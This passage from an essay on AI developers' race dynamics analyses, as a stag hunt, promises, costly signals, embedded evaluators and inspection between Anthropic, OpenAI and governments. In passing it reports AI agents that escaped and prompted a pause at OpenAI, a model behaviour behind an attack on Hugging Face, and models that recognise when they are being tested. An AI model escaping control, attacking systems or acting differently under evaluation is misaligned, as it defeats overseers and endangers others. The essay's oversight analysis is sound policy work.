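The models were also much more capable. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often an AI agent completes a real freelance project at least as well as a human professional. The best agent had scored 2.5% when researchers introduced the index in October 2025. In November OpenAI published its record of how well its base models predict unseen text. The evaluation group METR used that record to calculate, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, that the models' error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through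 2025.

These figures are a poor test of whether the September calls had any effect. Companies had probably begun training many of the autumn's models before Amodei's first essay, and METR's figure covers most of the year. Amodei and Altman had also said that progress would still be fast, only slower than it could have been, and nobody outside the companies can tell how fast it could have been.

The clearest evidence of a slowdown is Anthropic's decision to delay the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if necessary. The delay is therefore better evidence of caution than OpenAI's pauses, which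 followed embarrassing failures.

How much six weeks amounts to depends on the comparison. At seven times the old rate, a company makes as much progress in six weeks as it used to make in about ten months. But if it lost six weeks out of every year, it would still be moving about six times as fast as before. (This assumes that Anthropic's progress resembles OpenAI's and that everything stops during the delay, which it doesn't.)

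None of the known delays was a response to a rival's restraint. OpenAI stopped because its agents had escaped, and Anthropic waited to improve its own security and alignment. A stag hunter holds back because others do, and no company has yet had strong evidence that all its main rivals were holding back. Anthropic's delay now gives the others a small chance to respond by delaying too. If OpenAI or Google delayed a model because Anthropic had, that would be stronger evidence for a stag hunt than anything so far.

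### The charge against Anthropic, and its defence

On November 18, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The organisers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its pause pledge. Within a week, they counted more than 1,000 signatories, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark.

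The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to go faster, so they can't all have wanted Anthropic to slow down. They all accuse Anthropic of hypocrisy. But neither its racing while issuing warnings nor the February decision shows that Anthropic would keep racing if its rivals stopped.

Mowshowitz argues, more damagingly, that Anthropic's racing induces others to race. In a stag hunt, each company's conduct gives the others evidence of what to expect from it. A company that stays at the front because it fears its rivals gives them good reason to fear it, and so helps keep everyone in the worse equilibrium, whatever its own preferences.

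Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field, but he writes that a leading company can do more to pull the others toward better safety practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He tells recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic has sometimes done the right thing to its own disadvantage, but not always.

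Some of the history supports Amodei, since companies evidently do copy one another's precautions. Within months of Anthropic's first scaling policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and in September 2026 Altman quickly promised to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators. But if companies copy precautions to attract staff and customers, they are responding to that reward rather than to assurance that others will hold back, and the same reward would work on a developer tempted to race ahead while others held back. The practices that have spread this way also don't require a company to slow down.

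## Could promises, costly signals and inspection be enough without enforcement?

AI developers in a stag hunt who distrust one another could promise to hold back, make a sacrifice that an insincere rival would refuse, or let outsiders inspect their work. Promises are the easiest of these to make and to fake.

### Why a promise may carry no information

In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann argued that talk shouldn't help even in a stag hunt. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) tested his example, which has payoffs of R = 9, T = 8, P = 7 and S = 0. Whatever a player intends to do, she wants her partner to hunt the stag, because she then gets 9 instead of 0 if she hunts stag herself, and 8 instead of 7 if she hunts hare. She will therefore say "I'll hunt the stag" in either case, so her partner learns nothing from hearing it.

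Aumann's objection requires T > P, meaning that a player who defects does better if the other cooperates. In Skyrms's version of the game, a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, so a hare hunter has no reason to lie. In the LessWrong post's model of the AI race, T − P equals P − S, so it is positive in both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma. A developer that plans to race would rather race alone, because it then wins for sure instead of half the time. At a 20% risk, with the usual numbers, T is −1.00 and P is −1.60, so persuading the rival to stop is worth 0.60 to a developer that intends to keep racing. If a second racer adds danger, the deception is worth even more. Aumann's objection therefore applies to AI developers, and even a company determined to keep racing has good reason to endorse a slowdown.

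The economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin took Aumann's objection seriously but suspected that talk would work anyway. A player who expects her partner to believe her does best by keeping her word, which gets her 9 rather than 8. Farrell thought that the order of events mattered. Aumann's objection is compelling if she decides what to do before she speaks, but it is much less clear that she will lie if she speaks first and decides afterwards.

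### What happens when players can talk

Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross (1992) let players send messages before a stag hunt in which hare paid the same whatever the partner did (T = P). Clark and colleagues (1997) and Charness each used a game in which hare paid more if the partner chose stag (T > P), as Aumann's objection requires. The table gives the results as Charness reports them.

| Experiment | R, T, P, S | Who sent messages | Measure | Without messages | With messages |
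|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | 1000, 800, 800, 0 | One player | Pairs that both chose stag | 0% | 53% |
| Cooper and colleagues | 1000, 800, 800, 0 | Both players | Pairs that both chose stag | 0% | 90% |
| Clark and colleagues | 1000, 900, 700, 0 | Both players | Players who chose stag | 19% | 42% |
| Charness | 90, 80, 70, and 0, 10 or 50 | One player | Pairs that both chose stag | 13–21% | 84–88% |

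Clark and colleagues' results give Aumann some support. Their players announced stag 81% of the time but chose it only 42% of the time. Even when both players in a pair had announced stag, they followed through only half the time. In the researchers' repeat of Cooper and colleagues' game, in which nobody gains by lying, such pairs followed through 96% of the time.

Charness found that talk worked far better. He recruited 252 people, mostly students, at a university in Barcelona, and each played ten rounds with randomly changing partners. In each pair, one player wrote on a slip which option they intended to play, the other read it, and then both chose. Senders promised stag 95% of the time, and after such a promise senders and receivers each chose it 94% of the time. This hardly varied between games, although the required trust ranged from 67% to 88%. Without the slips, players chose stag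 less often as the rounds went on.

Two variations are more relevant to AI. In the first, senders had to commit to an action before writing their message, and the results were not dramatically different from those without messages, much as Farrell had expected. In the second, Charness replaced the stag hunt with a prisoner's dilemma (R = 90, T = 120, P = 70, S = 10). Senders still promised to cooperate 79% of the time, but they kept only about one in ten of those promises.

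The first variation suggests that rivals have more reason to believe a company's promise about a training run if the company makes it before planning or paying for the run. When AI leaders called for a slower pace in September 2026, though, their companies had probably already begun training several of the autumn's models.

Charness's players knew which game they were in, whereas AI developers have to guess one another's preferences. Suppose a rival is equally likely to be a stag hunter or to be tempted, and that each type behaves like the senders in the corresponding game. Stag hunters would then promise restraint 95% of the time and tempted developers 79%, so a promise would raise the chance that the rival is a stag hunter only from 50% to about 55%. But promising does change how a stag hunter behaves. Without messages, only about a third of Charness's players chose stag, while 94% of the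 senders who promised to choose it did so.

Taking both types into account, a developer that hears a promise can put the chance of its rival's restraint at about 56%. That is enough if the risk of catastrophe is 20%, where the required trust is 37.5%, but not if the risk is 12%, where it is 77%. The 56% estimate is probably too high, because a stag hunter unsure of its partner's preferences would be warier than the students were. Talk can apparently help a good deal when developers doubt only whether a like-minded rival will take the chance, but it does very little when they doubt what the rival wants.

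### Sacrifices that an exploiter would refuse

Andrew Kydd's theory of reassurance addresses that second doubt. In it, a state can prove its good intentions with a *costly signal*, a sacrifice that it would accept if it were willing to return cooperation, but not if it planned to exploit the other side.

Suppose that two developers are already racing, and that one could persuade the other to hold back by making a sacrifice worth c. A stag hunter would then hold back too, moving from a joint race to joint restraint and gaining R − P. A tempted developer would instead race alone and gain T − P. The signal works if c is larger than T − P and smaller than R − P.

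With W = 1, L = −0.5 and D = 9, a stag hunter that puts the risk at 20% gains 1.60 from convincing its rival, while a tempted developer that puts the risk at 5% gains 0.71.

| Developer | Sacrifice of 0.3 | Sacrifice of 1 | Sacrifice of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunter (20% risk) | Makes it | Makes it | Refuses |
| Tempted (5% risk) | Makes it | Refuses | Refuses |

The rival learns something only from the middle sacrifice, which is as large as the whole value of a safe win. A convincing signal requires such a large sacrifice because a developer can gain so much by deceiving its rival. If the rival has only an even chance of responding, the gains from a truce and from deception are both halved, and any sacrifice between about 0.36 and 0.80 would be convincing. A stag hunter that puts the risk barely above 10% can't send a convincing signal, because it gains less from a truce than the tempted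 developer gains from deception.

The example assumes that the sacrifice hurts both kinds of developer equally, but a better signal would hurt an exploiter more. Kydd's main historical case is Mikhail Gorbachev, who at the end of the Cold War gave up many of the things an expansionist Soviet Union would have needed. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union destroyed about 1,850 missiles and the United States about 850. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced a cut of half a million troops and the withdrawal of tank divisions from Eastern Europe, and the next year he let the region's communist governments fall. Withdrawing the tanks would have hurt a leader who planned to attack Western Europe more than one who didn't.

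Gorbachev's earlier halt to Soviet nuclear tests, in 1985, had achieved much less. The Reagan administration dismissed it as propaganda and said that the Soviets had just finished a round of testing. Even the later concessions could be explained another way, since the Soviet economy could hardly support so large an army. AI companies' gestures raise both problems, since a company can announce a pause just after finishing a model, or slow down because it is short of chips or has to fix its security.

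By Kydd's standard, money is a weak signal. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for independent evaluation. A developer planning to race could spend as much and would get useful testing without slowing down. Anthropic's six-week training delay and its 14-day wait before using a new model on its successors do slow it down. But they are short, the company can end them when it likes, and a developer tempted to race might accept both to improve its reputation before Congress writes a law.

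OpenAI decided in November to publish its record of how well its base models predict text, which is closer to the kind of signal Kydd had in mind. Outsiders used the record to estimate how fast the company was moving, which a developer with a secret lead would want to hide. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the release an excellent sign. But the record covers only the past, and OpenAI hasn't given up any ability to race.

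Letting in inspectors who can report on current, unreleased work would be harder to imitate. A developer that is holding back gives up some privacy, but one that is secretly racing risks losing the advantage it is racing for. Accepting real inspection is therefore a costly signal even before the inspectors find anything.

### The evaluators move in

The embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan would check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them.

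Outside testers had mostly examined finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this isn't enough, for three reasons. A model can do harm while only the company's own staff are using it. Much of the danger depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which testers can't assess from the model alone. And a model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo adds that no test of a final model could have caught the behaviour behind the attack on Hugging Face, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development.

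For a rival that wants assurance, testers' access to unreleased models matters most. A company can build a lead with models it hasn't released, so a tester who sees only public models can't tell whether the company is keeping to an agreed pace.

Inside access had some precedent. Early in 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR unusually direct access to private information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The two companies that promised embedded evaluators in September have since made more lasting arrangements.

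| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | METR, Accenture, and SecureBio | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Announced | September 18 (Accenture) and October 15 (METR) | November 16 |
| Access | Six METR employees have company equipment, workspace and internal tools | Selected models, training data, code and staff, depending on the assessment |
| Main subject so far | Risk reports, and how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Alignment and safeguards during training and internal use |
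| Control over publication | No veto; Anthropic decides what falls into set categories for redaction | In Apollo's case, OpenAI can ask for confidential material to be removed, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

The terms for METR, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), are clearly better than earlier ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was written under the old arrangement, in which METR's reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal report and Anthropic could have stopped them from publishing. Anthropic let them publish the review and removed nothing from it.

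OpenAI's arrangement is narrower than the employee-level access Altman pledged in September. METR's first assessment covers one training run, OpenAI's largest so far in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can say when OpenAI has refused. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge, whereas OpenAI presented it as meeting its commitments under the White House accord. Rivals can compare the pledge with what followed when deciding how far to believe OpenAI's next promise.

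### What one inspection found

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best available test of whether an evaluator could vouch for a company's pace. From August 12 to October 29, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and interviews with researchers. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

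The inspection produced clearer information than Anthropic had published. In August the company had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), in its private report the company put its best estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

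METR's own conclusion was less precise. Most of its team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about 2 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. If Anthropic and Google had agreed to go no faster than 1.5 times the old pace, METR could not have told Google with any confidence whether Anthropic was complying, even after almost three months inside the company.

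Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Competitors that inspect one another will keep facing this problem, because the details that would best convince Google that Anthropic is going slowly may also help Google go faster. A stag hunter wouldn't want to speed up its rivals either, so the redactions aren't in themselves a sign of bad faith, but they leave everyone outside Anthropic relying on METR's judgment.

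Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Companies mostly learn about one another's work from public documents, she says, because antitrust law and social awkwardness discourage private exchanges. Published evidence would also let outside scientists judge the evaluators, making it harder for a company to choose a friendly one. But she says companies' safety claims are too general to verify or disprove cleanly, so inspectors have little to check until the industry agrees on standards. A limit on computing power or a waiting period would be easier to check than a claim that a model is safe.

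Inspection findings can also reach rivals late. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, the evaluators agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed little catastrophic risk. But they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The public learned this 16 weeks after July 15, and Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* shows that delays like this make a slower pace harder to sustain. METR's staff knew before the public did, so evaluators could shorten the delay considerably if companies let them warn rivals at once.

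An evaluator can also be too close to the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the companies they assess. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four evaluators, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. There is no settled way to pay for independent evaluation. By December 15, Anthropic says, it will propose ways for governments to support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

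### How good does an inspector have to be?

Imperfect inspection can still be enough. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is holding back. Suppose also that an inspector gives a clean report to 95% of companies that are holding back, and mistakenly gives one to some that are racing.

| Racing companies that get a clean report | Confidence in the rival after a clean report |
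|---|---|
| 80% | 34% |
| 40% | 50% |
| 12% | 77% |

At a 20% risk of catastrophe, the required trust is 37.5%, and restraint would be the developer's better choice even if an inspector missed two in five racing companies. At a 12% risk, the inspector can miss no more than about one in eight. Weak inspection may therefore be enough for developers that are very afraid of catastrophe, while those only just worried enough to hold back if others do need very good inspection.

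These figures apply only if the inspector checks what the rival is worried about. Most of the inspection work at OpenAI concerns whether models behave badly and whether the safeguards would catch them. A company could pass all of those checks and still be developing AI as fast as it can. Since METR now works inside both companies, it could in principle measure their pace in the same way and tell each whether the other was keeping to a limit, without revealing details either wants to protect.

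### Between Washington and Beijing

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Both governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), promised a further exchange in November. Before the summit, officials had also discussed early warnings of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. But the leaders parted without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026).

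Aumann's objection applies to some of what the two governments might say on a hotline. If Chinese AI agents broke into an American network, Beijing would say it was an accident whether or not it was. A warning about an escaped system that threatens both countries is easier to believe, because the sender usually gains nothing by inventing it. The hotline could therefore help prevent an accident from turning into a conflict, but it doesn't let either government find out how fast the other is building AI.

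Harack and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that whether states can reach an agreement on AI may depend on whether they can check that others are complying. The 1987 US-Soviet missile treaty is an encouraging precedent, since American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for years and watched what left it. Large training runs also leave physical traces, because they need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity.

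Software is harder to inspect than missiles. A data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is serving customers, running safety tests or training a more powerful model. A state can copy a finished model onto a few drives, and a better training method may leave no physical trace. Inspectors would have to see what the chips were doing without learning secrets each government considers vital to its security. Two states could probably check a ban on very large training runs sooner than a limit on how fast AI improves itself. Amodei welcomes the hotline but wants to keep the controls on chip exports, which slow China down whatever it promises.

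### When assurance isn't enough

Companies could manage without enforcement if every developer capable of causing a catastrophe feared it enough to prefer joint restraint to racing alone. They would also need rules clear enough for an evaluator to check, and they would have to learn of a breach while they could still respond. Promises would then help them coordinate, and inspection would remove much of the remaining doubt. Anthropic and OpenAI have the beginnings of such a system, though neither has yet used it to hold the other to a common pace.

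The case for enforcement is clearest when a rival doesn't share the others' fear, as Meta may not, because it would be tempted to race even if it were sure the others would hold back. The other developers could first try to change its mind about the danger, and the kind of evidence Cotra wants might do that. In the usual example, a developer that raised its estimate of the danger from 5% to 15% would no longer be tempted. If the rival looked at the evidence and still disagreed, only a large enough penalty would make it hold back.

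Heavier fines for racing do little good if companies can make progress undetected, so a government would first need to make inspection reliable. It can compel access, question employees under oath and punish concealment, so it may be able to find what an invited evaluator would miss. If the companies were all stag hunters, each preferring restraint as long as the others held back, reliable inspection might be all they needed from the government.

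The last case is a single defection that nobody can undo. Here developers may accept less assurance than everyone else should. In the earlier example of six developers and a 20% risk, each does better by holding back if it sees at least a 34% chance that the other five will all do the same. All six could therefore rationally hold back while believing there was a two-in-three chance that somebody else was racing. Even if each developer had a 95% chance of holding back, there would be about a one-in-four chance that at least one raced.

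People outside the companies might reasonably refuse to accept those odds, whatever game the developers are playing. A fine after the event would not help them. They would need an authority that could anticipate a dangerous training run and stop it before it finished.
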